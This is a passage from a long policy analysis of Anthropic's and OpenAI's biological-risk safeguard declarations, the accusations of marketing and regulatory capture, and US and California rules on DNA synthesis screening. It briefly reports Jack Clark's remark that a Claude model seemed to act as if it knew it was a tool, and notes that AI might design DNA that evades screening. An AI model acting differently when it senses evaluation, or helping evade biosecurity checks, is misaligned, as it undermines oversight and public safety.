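The Stack made the marketing accusation most directly, saying that a cynic might wonder about the "marketing utility" of Anthropic's warnings about Claude Opus 4. It offered no evidence of Anthropic's motives. It also wrongly reported that Anthropic had put both new Claude models at ASL-3. Anthropic kept the smaller one, Claude Sonnet 4, at ASL-2 despite its borderline virology scores. A company that only wanted to advertise danger could easily have put both models at ASL-3, though it would have had the most reason to advertise its flagship, Opus 4.

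In July 2025 the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued, in *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, that OpenAI's declaration had made the marketing explanation much harder to believe. He could see why people might say that Anthropic was paranoid or "trying to sell us something", but he found it implausible that OpenAI was. He did not explain why, but presumably he meant that Anthropic has built its reputation on safety and OpenAI has less to gain by sounding cautious. The fact that two competitors with different reputations made the same decision is some evidence that the tests worried both of them. But OpenAI had interests too. In June its policy chief, Chris Lehane, had used the biological warning to argue for US-led AI infrastructure.

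A commenter on Mowshowitz's post raised the possibility of "safety-washing", in which a company builds safeguards that look serious but would not stop anyone "moderately determined". On this view, OpenAI was advertising its own caution rather than the model's power. Outsiders can partly check this suspicion by attacking the safeguards, even if they don't know the company's motives.

Legislators and AI executives had linked biological risk to regulation well before either company made its declaration. *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats* (2024), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, described how early claims about chatbots and bioweapons had fed demands for heavy-handed rules. Some legislators cited biological threats when they called for a federal agency to oversee AI developers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted regulation of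 models "that could help create novel biological agents". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Congress that without more guardrails AI could let many more people carry out a large-scale biological attack. ITIF argued that such regulation would be premature, an objection that could be right even if both men sincerely believed what they said.

Anthropic did not ask for a law when it announced ASL-3, but in February 2026 it said it had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade governments and other developers to act. This is the best evidence that Anthropic's declaration was partly a bid for political influence. It does not show regulatory capture unless the rules Anthropic wanted would have favoured Anthropic.

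### What David Sacks was answering

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI "czar", wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reported for Bloomberg that Sacks was responding to a post by Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy. Lee (2025), in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, identified the post as an essay about Clark's fear of AI. Anthropic had activated ASL-3 almost five months before Sacks's post.

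In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) compared people today to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds only clothes on a chair, but people who look closely at AI find "true creatures". Clark said he was "deeply afraid" because AI systems develop more complicated goals as they get smarter and were starting to help build their own successors. He added that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had just released, sometimes seemed to act as if it knew it was a tool.

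Clark mentioned bioweapons once in the essay, in a list of dangers that he thought experts should spend "a bit less time" discussing so that they could listen to the public. The same issue of his newsletter had a separate item about specialised AI tools designing proteins that get past the screening of DNA orders. He did not mention ASL-3 in either piece.

Sacks was attacking a whole strategy, which could include the biological declaration, but he did not address whether Claude could help a novice make a weapon. Clark's essay gave some support to his criticism on regulation. It said that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things", and that Clark's listeners should have policy ideas ready for one. A suspicious reader could take this as a plan to exploit fear, but Clark also urged the public to "force us" to publish data on jobs, child safety and misaligned AI,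 which would apply to Anthropic as well.

### The replies

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The Decoder traced the dispute to SB 53, a California law that requires transparency from AI developers and protects whistleblowers. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the law publicly, which Clark said it did because Congress was moving slowly. He also said that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit everyone, and compared such rules to the labels on food and medicine.

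A week after Sacks's post, Amodei (2025) gave a fuller answer in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He pointed out that SB 53 exempts any company with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers, so damaging them made no sense for the company.

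The exemption is a good answer to Sacks's charge, because a law that spares small companies does little direct harm to start-ups. Amodei's argument about customers is weaker. Many start-ups buy AI models instead of building them, so Anthropic could value those customers and still gain from rules that held back the few start-ups competing with it.

The exemption does not rule out the broader suspicion that SB 53 gives Anthropic a commercial advantage over large rivals. The law makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols, which Anthropic had done since 2023, so it required little change from Anthropic and more from any large rival that had disclosed less. Any such advantage is different from the one Sacks described, and the public could reasonably want the disclosure anyway.

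Sacks also overstated Anthropic's influence when he called it "principally responsible" for state regulation. Amodei noted that Anthropic was one of many organisations that had opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and that the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against the ban. Opposition that broad is unlikely to have depended on one company.

Reid Hoffman, a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock, defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys". He said that Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI were all trying to deploy AI thoughtfully and safely. He also said that Greylock had invested in Anthropic, according to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025). He essentially vouched for Anthropic's character, and did not address SB 53 or the evidence for any particular warning. Sacks responded by attacking Hoffman's politics, and Elon Musk, whose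 company xAI competes with Anthropic, endorsed Sacks in one word.

Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, more specifically accused safety groups of trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through their influence in California. He was objecting to one state setting national policy, an objection that would apply even if every warning were sincere.

404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* interpreted Amodei's statement as an attempt to calm investors, who were watching a senior official publicly attack the company. If so, talking about danger had created a business problem for Anthropic, alongside any benefit it brought.

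### Mythos and the "DMV for AI"

The accusations returned in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and said it was too dangerous to release to the public. The company was mainly worried about hacking, because Mythos had found thousands of serious security vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave about 40 companies access so they could find and fix weaknesses in important software.

Small (2026), in *Anthropic Warns Its New AI Could Enable ‘Weapons We Can’t Even Envision,’* reported for Entrepreneur that critics thought Anthropic's warning was a marketing ploy. The headline attributed the quoted words to Anthropic, but in the article they came from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI researcher who also mentioned biological weapons. Someone who read only the headline would think Anthropic had made a more dramatic claim than the one Small reported.

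Small also treated the two accusations as one. He wrote that critics including Sacks accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", which he explained as using safety warnings for marketing. He quoted only those two words from Sacks, so it is unclear whether Sacks had said anything new about Mythos. The other named critic, Perry Metzger of the policy group Alliance for the Future, said that the hype had "spread like wildfire" because of the warning. That may well be true, but the attention the warning drew does not show why Anthropic gave it.

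Keeping a model from the public is expensive, which makes it less likely that the declarations were only marketing. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI sold the models they warned about, but Anthropic later gave up general sales of Mythos, its most capable model. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that Anthropic was giving programme participants $100 million in credits to use Mythos and donating $4 million to open-source security. However, the participants included Apple, Google and Microsoft, and free credits are a common way to win large customers. The programme could both protect the public and promote Claude.

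Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture in August 2026, when he was no longer AI czar. The occasion was an episode of the podcast he co-hosts, on which the investor Gavin Baker said he had heard that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be "the only private company in the world". An Anthropic spokesperson called this "complete and utter nonsense". Kahn (2026) described the argument that followed in the Fortune article *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

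Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller competitors, by exempting companies with low revenue, low training costs or less capable models. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but blamed the enormous cost of computing. Sacks replied by comparing a regulatory agency to a DMV, the American office that licenses drivers. He said it would make developers queue for approval of their models and handicap the United States against China.

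By this point Sacks was arguing mainly that the rules would be harmful, which is a separate question from whether Anthropic sincerely wanted them. Kahn thought Sacks was presenting a false choice between regulation and competition. Kahn wrote that large restaurant chains probably comply with food safety rules more easily than small restaurants do, but that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison shows that safety rules and competition can coexist, but not that they would in AI, where a new competitor needs far more money than a new restaurant does.

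Baker's own complaint is hard to reconcile with the idea that warnings are good marketing. He blamed Amodei for turning the public against AI, which he said was making business difficult for AI companies. Warnings could still impress corporate buyers while alarming everyone else, but a critic who makes both accusations has to explain which customers the warnings attract.

| Critic | Date | Target | Accusation |
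|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF | April 2024 | Biological warnings, before the declarations | They encourage premature regulation |
| The Stack | Soon after the May 2025 launch | Anthropic's biological declaration | Marketing, raised as a possibility |
| Commenter on Mowshowitz's post | July 2025 | OpenAI's safeguards for ChatGPT agent | Safety-washing, raised as a possibility |
| Sacks | October 2025 | Clark's essay and Anthropic's general strategy | Regulatory capture |
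| Metzger | April 2026 | The Mythos warning, mainly about hacking | Hype |
| Baker | August 2026 | Amodei's public statements about AI | Turning the public against AI |
| Sacks | August 2026 | Anthropic's approach to regulation | Regulatory capture |

### How much would an insincere declaration cost?

Outsiders cannot see a company's motives. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, wrote that intentions are "not the sorts of things that can be detected", and suggested looking at how hard a signal is to fake. For example, some gazelles leap high when they see a predator, which a slow or sick animal could not do convincingly, but harmless frogs can copy the bright colours that poisonous frogs use to warn predators.

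A company's statement is more credible when making it insincerely would harm the company. This is called *costly signalling*.

Suppose a declaration commits a company to safeguards costing $10 million a year and brings publicity worth $6 million. A company that thinks the danger is imaginary would lose $4 million by declaring, so it doesn't declare. A company that believes in the danger and values the chance to prevent harm at $8 million would gain $4 million, so it does. Since only the sincere company declares, a declaration is good evidence of sincerity. But if the publicity were worth $12 million, both companies would declare, and a declaration would no longer show which one was sincere.

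The total cost of a declaration therefore matters less than whether that cost exceeds the publicity and other benefits. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described four kinds of costly signal in 2023. Its examples are different, but each kind has a rough counterpart in Anthropic's declaration.

| Kind of cost | When the company pays | Counterpart in Anthropic's declaration |
|---|---|---|
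| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks a public promise | The Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Building the security controls |
| Installment costs | Over time | Running classifiers and blocking some legitimate queries |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can earn some of the money back | Research that makes classifiers cheaper and more accurate |

The security controls are the weakest evidence of sincerity, even though they may have been expensive. A model's weights are among an AI company's most valuable possessions, so a company that did not believe in biological risk would still want to protect them from thieves and competitors. Anthropic reported that limiting outgoing data had improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks in general. Its figure of more than 100 controls is also hard to interpret, because the total depends on what counts as a separate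 control, as Adler (2025) pointed out in *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?*.

The classifiers are better evidence that the concern is sincere, because they use computing power during normal operation and a company that thought the danger was imaginary could save money by turning them off. But when Anthropic announced ASL-3, it described the extra cost only as "moderate", which is too vague to compare with any marketing or regulatory benefit.

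Blocked legitimate queries should be the most convincing cost of the declaration, because a frustrated biologist can switch to a competitor. In its longer report on ASL-3, Anthropic called such mistakes inevitable but said it had significantly reduced them before launch, expected them to affect only a narrow range of traffic, and would exempt some vetted customers. Jared Kaplan told Perrigo, "We really don't want to impact customers". Anthropic was right to spare legitimate users, but the fewer it inconvenienced, the less business it risked by making the declaration.

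Promises are credible only if breaking them harms the company that made them. In March 2025 Anthropic abandoned its commitment to define ASL-4 in advance, and in February 2026 it abandoned its pledge to pause. Its annual revenue, projected from recent sales, still rose from $47 billion in May 2026 to $65 billion in August, according to Kahn. Nobody knows how fast it would have grown otherwise, but customers evidently did not punish the company severely.

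The declarations did improve both Anthropic's and OpenAI's reputations. NTI praised OpenAI's caution, and Steven Adler, who had led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI before leaving, found Anthropic's documentation impressive. Anthropic also got attention from the TIME exclusive. It gained some influence too, as Adler cited Opus 4 as a warning sign a week after its launch in arguing for mandatory safety testing.

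The effect of a declaration on sales is much harder to determine. Anthropic's revenue grew quickly after May 2025, but Kahn reported strong demand for its coding tools, which would explain much of the growth. None of the critics identified a customer who had chosen Claude or ChatGPT because it might be dangerous.

### The incentive to say nothing

Ho and Berg noted that companies have an incentive to under-report, since a company can avoid the burdens of a declaration by concluding that its model is safely below the threshold. Adler added that careful testing puts a company at a competitive disadvantage, because a rival that tests less can release its model first.

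This incentive is strongest for a company whose safeguards are not ready, because it must delay the product, weaken the rule or conclude that the model does not need those safeguards. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it launched Opus 4. Adler thought the company had acted just in time to comply "nominally" with its own rules, though perhaps not in spirit.

*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on LessWrong, found that the agent performed about as well as o3 on OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI treated the agent but not o3 as High, so the scores alone do not explain the different decisions. OpenAI's stated concern about gradual improvement may explain them. The agent could also browse websites and carry out long tasks, which might make it more useful to an attacker than its scores suggest. Or OpenAI may have waited to declare High capability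 until its safeguards were ready.

If that is what happened, the timing was strategic, but the strategy was nearly the opposite of marketing, because a company that profited from sounding dangerous would have wanted to declare o3 as well.

Anthropic argues that a good policy can reverse these incentives. It says its own policy gives it a commercial reason to build protections early and has created a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete to have the best safety systems. Kaplan told Perrigo that if Anthropic could restrain itself without losing money, other companies might improve their practices too.

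OpenAI introduced similar protections two months after Anthropic, and other developers later adopted similar classifiers. This is consistent with a race to the top, but OpenAI had its own policy and had warned in June that High models were coming, so it might have done the same without Anthropic's example. Adler also pointed out that Western companies' safety practices still varied widely, and that some had not kept earlier promises about testing.

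This argument is in tension with costly signalling. Competitors are more likely to copy cheap safeguards, but these are weak evidence that a company believes in the danger. If Anthropic makes its protections affordable for every company, the public will be safer but less able to tell which companies are sincere.

### What evidence could separate precaution from strategy?

How a company publicises a declaration is one clue to its motive. OpenAI put its second High declaration in the *GPT-5* system card and focused its launch publicity on other things. If it had been using biological danger to promote the model, it would have featured the danger in that publicity. Anthropic published a separate announcement about ASL-3 and gave TIME an interview, which could have been either a public warning or promotion.

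The caveats are also evidence against a purely promotional motive, because a company exaggerating its model's power would not normally volunteer that it had no definitive evidence of that power. But they are only modest evidence of sincerity, since a caveat can also protect a company from blame if the danger turns out to be imaginary.

A more demanding test is whether a company keeps its safeguards after the attention fades. In July 2026 Anthropic still promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which is some evidence that its declaration was a precaution, although removing them would also have been embarrassing. Anthropic could provide stronger evidence by stating in advance which test results would lead it to remove the protections and letting outsiders check those results.

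Internal records would be the most direct evidence. They would support the precaution reading if they showed that researchers concluded a model needed safeguards before anyone discussed publicity, and the signalling reading if they showed that executives asked for a declaration first and looked for test results afterwards. Whistleblowers could reveal such records, and Anthropic's support for a law that protects whistleblowers is a small point in its favour.

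A separate test for regulatory capture is whether a company supports rules that would hurt its own business. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is not very revealing, because the company already published its safety policy. It would be more informative if Anthropic backed a binding rule that stopped it from releasing a profitable model, or opposed a rule that mainly burdened its competitors.

Even good evidence of a commercial motive would not show that a declaration was insincere. People in a company can support the same decision for different reasons, as Johannes Heidecke and Lehane appeared to do when they spoke to Axios about OpenAI's June warning. Rosenstock argues that people who write an ethical commitment may mean it, yet it may still be a poor guide to what their company will do under pressure. Anthropic designed its policy so that safety would benefit the company commercially. If the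 policy works as intended, the cautious choice will usually also be in the company's interest, and observers can distinguish the two motives only when caution would hurt the business.

Rosenstock also warns that rewarding a signal changes what it means, because people begin sending it for the reward. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, no company had tested how customers, journalists and officials would react to such a declaration. Companies that declared later could see that Anthropic's declaration had brought praise and had not driven customers away, so their declarations are weaker evidence of sincerity, though they may be just as sincere.

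## How did policymakers interpret the declarations?

Anthropic had hoped that reaching a capability threshold would help persuade governments to act. Less than four weeks after Claude Opus 4's release, scholars advising California's governor cited the model's new safeguards. Later federal measures are harder to credit to the declarations, because most grew out of an effort to control synthetic DNA that had begun more than twenty years earlier.

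### California cited Claude Opus 4

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. He asked three scholars to help the state develop a different approach, and their working group published its final report on 17 June 2025, the day before OpenAI's forecast about future models. The group wrote as independent scholars advising the state, and its report did not set policy or take a position on any particular bill.

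*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) said that evidence of AI adding to the CBRN risk from novices had grown since the veto, and even since the report's March draft. Much of this evidence came from the developers: "Frontier AI companies' own reporting reveals concerning capability jumps across threat categories." In February, for example, Anthropic reported a "substantial probability" that its next model might need ASL-3 safeguards. In April, OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. In May, Anthropic added the ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4.

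This is a mild version of the alarm reading, since it treats the declaration as a sign that a danger has grown. Anthropic's second statement was weaker evidence of a trend than a second warning usually is, because the company had decided after the first to protect its next top model in any case. The activation in May therefore did little to confirm the forecast. Bommasani and colleagues also cited a virology test on which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts, which was better evidence that models were improving.

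Bommasani and colleagues also misstated Anthropic's caveat. They wrote that the company "could not rule out that these safeguards were not needed". The second "not" is a mistake, because Anthropic could not rule out that the safeguards *were* needed. Fortune had made much the same mistake in May. The intended meaning is fairly clear from the context, but a legislator who took the sentence literally might wonder why Anthropic had added safeguards.

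They then wrote that Opus 4 had "demonstrated" CBRN-related capabilities, including helping users get dual-use biological knowledge (which has both peaceful and harmful uses) and source nuclear-grade uranium. Neither capability shows that a novice could make a weapon with the model's help, which was the question Anthropic had left open.

Elsewhere they were more careful, and followed an international scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio in listing AI-enabled biological attacks among the risks for which the evidence was growing but unclear. Some experts thought such risks were decades away, while others thought society-wide harm could come within months. They also adopted the review's idea of an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may waste effort on measures that prove unnecessary, but one that waits for stronger evidence may be too late to prevent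 the harm. Ho and Berg had defended Anthropic's decision on similar grounds four days earlier.

The working group advised "trust but verify", which is closest to the accountability reading. It recommended public disclosure, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harmful incidents. Bommasani and colleagues compared AI with tobacco and oil, whose producers had misrepresented important evidence, but said they were not attributing the same motives to AI companies. Many AI developers had published policies with thresholds that would trigger safety measures, but Bommasani and colleagues wrote that "only time will bear out whether these public declarations are matched by" real accountability.

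The comparison with tobacco companies gives more reason to doubt an AI developer's reassurances, such as OpenAI's unexplained judgement that o3 was below its High threshold, than its warnings. Tobacco companies had an interest in denying that their product was harmful, whereas an AI company that admits its model might be dangerous takes on extra work and restrictions. It is therefore consistent to rely on companies' own reports of danger while warning against taking companies at their word.

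### SB 53 made the paperwork compulsory

State Senator Scott Wiener, who had also written SB 1047, took up much of this advice in SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, and to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. Anthropic and OpenAI were already producing both kinds of document, as safety policies and system cards.

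SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One way a model could contribute is by giving expert-level help in making or releasing a CBRN weapon. The definition excludes information that people could find in similar form without AI. This matches the working group's advice to focus on *marginal risk*, the danger that a model adds to those society already faces from older technologies such as search engines. Novice uplift, which the companies try to measure, is one form of marginal risk.

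SB 53 doesn't specify what test result would make a model too dangerous. Companies still set their own thresholds and decide whether a model has crossed them, so a declaration that "we cannot rule it out" would be just as hard to challenge under the law as it was in May 2025. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, Perrigo pointed out that the company faced no outside penalty for violating its own policy. The main change is that California can now seek up to $1 million for each violation, although that is a small sum for a company of Anthropic's size.

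SB 53 would also have partly addressed Garrison Lovely's complaint that Anthropic had quietly dropped its promise about ASL-4. It requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change. Anthropic could still have narrowed its security standard eight days before it released Opus 4 and waited until three weeks after the launch to explain why.

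Wiener's law does less to verify what companies report. It protects whistleblowers and sets up a channel for reporting serious incidents, as the working group had recommended. Large developers must disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any.

### Federal policy was already under way

President Donald Trump signed an executive order on the safety of biological research on 5 May 2025, 17 days before Anthropic activated ASL-3. The order led federal agencies to start revising or replacing the government's rules on buying synthetic DNA, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a web page from the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR). The April 2024 rules already made screening a condition of federal funding for life sciences research.

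Laboratories can order DNA from companies that make it to a given genetic sequence. Before filling an order, a company that screens checks whether the sequence comes from a dangerous pathogen or toxin and whether the customer is legitimate. Concern about this trade dates from 2002, when scientists made a poliovirus by chemical synthesis (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). Private developers had written screening software by the mid-2000s, and DNA companies formed a consortium in 2009 to develop voluntary safeguards.

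Some members of Congress had also connected gene synthesis screening with AI before either company's declaration. Their *Gene Synthesis Screening Letter* (2024), released by the Office of Rep. Julia Brownley, cited a report on how AI could help people develop biological weapons. It called for regular tests in which outsiders try to order dangerous sequences.

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, six days after OpenAI's declaration about ChatGPT agent. *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, describes gene synthesis screening as one of the plan's critical safeguards. The administration wanted institutions with federal research funding to buy only from gene synthesis suppliers that check sequences and customers, and it wanted to enforce this rather than rely on suppliers' assurances. It also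 proposed that suppliers share information about suspicious customers and that a federal centre evaluate advanced AI models for national security risks.

The plan came out six days after OpenAI's announcement, too soon for the announcement to have shaped it much. Anthropic's declaration came two months before the plan and could have had more influence, but the plan's screening proposals continued work that Trump had already ordered in early May. The plan is good evidence that the administration took the general worry about AI and biology seriously, but weak evidence that it was responding to either company. Less than three months after the plan came out, the administration's AI czar, David Sacks, accused Anthropic of fear-mongering.

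The UK AI Security Institute dealt with one of the declared products more directly, by attacking ChatGPT agent's safeguards before launch. This was the kind of verification the California group wanted, but it tested only the safeguards and could not show whether the agent would help a novice.

In July 2026 the White House issued a broader policy on high-risk biological research. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, on the policy's principles. He wrote that all of biomedical research must assess and monitor risks, and that researchers, institutions and funders would be accountable for reporting them. The policy treats AI as another hazard for biologists to monitor, and Bhattacharya's principles assign no duties to AI developers.

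### The AI companies' letter about DNA

On 3 June 2026, the heads of four competing AI developers published a joint letter asking Congress to require screening of synthetic DNA and RNA orders. They were Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Microsoft AI's Mustafa Suleyman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. Two think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for Progress, organised the letter. Dozens of biologists and former national security officials also signed it, along with executives of companies that make DNA.

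*In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) states that AI systems now outperform PhD-level virologists on questions about difficult laboratory procedures in their own fields. Its signatories called the evidence about present-day threats "genuinely mixed", but saw "a real possibility" that AI would erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons from bad actors. They therefore wanted suppliers to check sequences and customers before shipping, and makers of DNA synthesis machines to do the same. They also wanted suppliers to keep records so that investigators could trace an order that got past the first check, including one that looked harmless on its own.

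The letter mentions neither ASL-3 nor High capability, but its position on AI is close to the caveats of 2025, because the signatories did not claim to know that models could already help a novice make a weapon. They also wrote that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". That helps explain how Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who had called the risk "very real" in 2025, could sign the same letter as Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*.

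Press coverage made the letter sound more certain than it was. In Fortune, *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) ran under a headline in which the executives warned that AI "is making it too easy" to design and create bioweapons, although the signatories had written about a possible future. The text of the Fortune article and Quartz (2026) both included the words "real possibility", but neither reported that the signatories considered the evidence mixed or that their case for screening did not depend on AI. Reporters had treated the companies' caveats in much the same way a year earlier.

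Christine Wormuth, the president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), said the next day that she had signed because mandatory screening was "a practical, effective solution" at a time when technology was outpacing safeguards. Josh Wentzel of the Foundation for American Innovation told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal was "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial".

It had some opponents, who argued, according to Quartz, citing The Wall Street Journal, that deciding which sequences are dangerous is subjective and that compliance costs could burden smaller companies. The first objection is a reason to have a single official standard, since suppliers that screen voluntarily already have to make these judgements. The second is more serious, although small companies that screen now already pay for it and have to compete with companies that don't screen.

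### What Congress and the White House did

The letter asked Congress to act "this session". Congress had several bills, and the one that advanced furthest would not require anyone to screen.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 3029 | Pays for research and voluntary screening standards | Passed the House on 20 July 2026 and went to a Senate committee the next day |
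| S. 3741 | Has the Commerce Department write binding rules | Introduced on 29 January 2026; not law by 12 November |
| H.R. 10197 | Aims to improve the security of DNA synthesis across interstate and foreign trade | Introduced on 31 August 2026; not law by 12 November |
| NSTM-6, a White House policy | Makes federally funded researchers use suppliers that screen | Issued on 5 November 2026; fully in force in October 2027 |

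The House passed H.R. 3029 less than seven weeks after the letter, but its sponsors had introduced it in April 2025, before either company's declaration. The bill would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) $5 million a year from 2027 to 2031, according to BillTrack50's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*. Its aims include managing the risks that AI poses in biological engineering. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee advertised on its page, *The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, that the bill strengthens biosecurity "without regulation". In the floor debate, a supporter said the standards would help keep the industry and its jobs in America (Congressional Record, 2026). The letter may have helped the bill advance, but the letter's signatories had asked for a legal requirement.

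S. 3741, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), is much closer to the request. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, proposed that the Commerce Department write binding rules. According to the Washington Examiner, these would cover every supplier selling to American customers. The bill was already four months old when the AI executives signed the letter, so the letter added support to an existing proposal.

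The White House acted first, with a policy called NSTM-6. According to Hayley Severance and Jake Jordan in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, researchers with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must use NIST-verified software to screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA). They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years.

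The policy is stronger than the 2024 rules, which let suppliers certify their own compliance. But it does not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals without federal research funding, and a would-be attacker is more likely to be one of these than a federal grant holder. Suppliers might choose to screen all their customers for convenience, but they are not required to. A future administration can also rewrite the policy without Congress.

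The letter deserves little credit for NSTM-6, which the White House issued 15 months late under the executive order of May 2025. Severance and Jordan wanted lawmakers to combine S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 into a single law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. By mid-November, even supporters of mandatory screening were no longer counting on a law passing in the session that the letter's signatories had named.

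*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in Science, describes several biosecurity specialists' reservations about the new policy. Drew Endy of Stanford University, who had signed the letter, thought the move from voluntary to verified screening was real progress but doubted that NIST would have enough money for the work. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, another signatory, welcomed the policy but worried about the 50-nucleotide limit, because someone could order many shorter pieces from different suppliers and join them together.

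### Why DNA suppliers and not AI models?

Even with a chatbot's advice, a person who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence needs the DNA. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) calls synthetic DNA an "outstanding" chokepoint for governing biotechnology. The three are from Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation whose founders signed the letter. Active Site's volunteers received their materials from the researchers, but a real attacker would have to find a supplier, who could refuse.

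A DNA supplier can stop a customer whichever AI model advised them, and even if they learned from textbooks and never used AI. OpenAI's classifiers protect only OpenAI's services, not a rival's chatbot or a model that someone has stolen or downloaded and stripped of its safeguards.

Legislators can also require DNA suppliers to screen orders without deciding how much help from an AI model is too much or how to measure it. The declarations left those questions open, and Anthropic could not settle them for its own model. A screening rule requires a list of dangerous sequences and a way to check customers. Both are hard to get right, but the industry has been working on them since the 2000s, and both sceptics and believers in AI risk can support them.

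In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) attributes the political momentum for screening to bipartisan concern about national security, industry support and biosecurity-related incidents. Hopkins also notes similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and expects that American rules could spread screening abroad because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers.

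The AI executives may have supported the letter because it asked Congress to regulate another industry and put almost no burden on their own companies. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence of how worried they are, and the letter could draw attention away from rules for AI models. But this explanation doesn't fit the other signatories well. Emily Leproust, the chief executive of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, signed a request for rules that would bind her own company, and most of the biologists had no AI product to protect. Amodei had also supported SB 53, which does apply to AI developers.

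Twist has a commercial interest, though, because large suppliers that already screen would gain if the law imposed the same cost on cheaper rivals. Hopkins lists regulatory capture among the risks of screening policy, and the opponents' worry about small companies is similar. Whether the rules would unfairly favour large suppliers depends on how expensive the verified software is, which NIST can influence.

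The protection would also have gaps, even under Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030. Monrad and colleagues want more than 80% of suppliers to screen, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80% of suppliers screened, and nine in ten of those caught a particular order, 72% of suppliers would stop it. An attacker who tried three suppliers at random would have about a 63% chance of finding at least one that would fill the order, unless the first refusal was reported and led to an FBI visit. An attacker who knew which companies did not screen could go straight to one of them. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies that make it hard for attackers to tell which suppliers are lax.

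AI could widen these gaps. In Anthropic's tests, its 2025 models never designed DNA fragments that would both assemble into a virus and get past screening, but a later model might. Severance and Jordan therefore want NIST to test screening software against AI-designed sequences. If AI tools become good at disguising dangerous DNA, the safety of the DNA supply will depend partly on the safeguards in those tools, and legislators will be unable to treat AI safeguards and DNA screening as separate problems.

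Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told Science, as 王 reports, that there are many ways to alter DNA without ordering it from scratch, and that the new federal policy does not cover the many benchtop machines already in use. Wormuth likewise described screening as one of several layers of defence, including *managed access* (limiting who can use sensitive tools). Gronvall wanted more money for vaccines and preparing hospitals, which would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate.

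## What did users, scientists and the wider public think?

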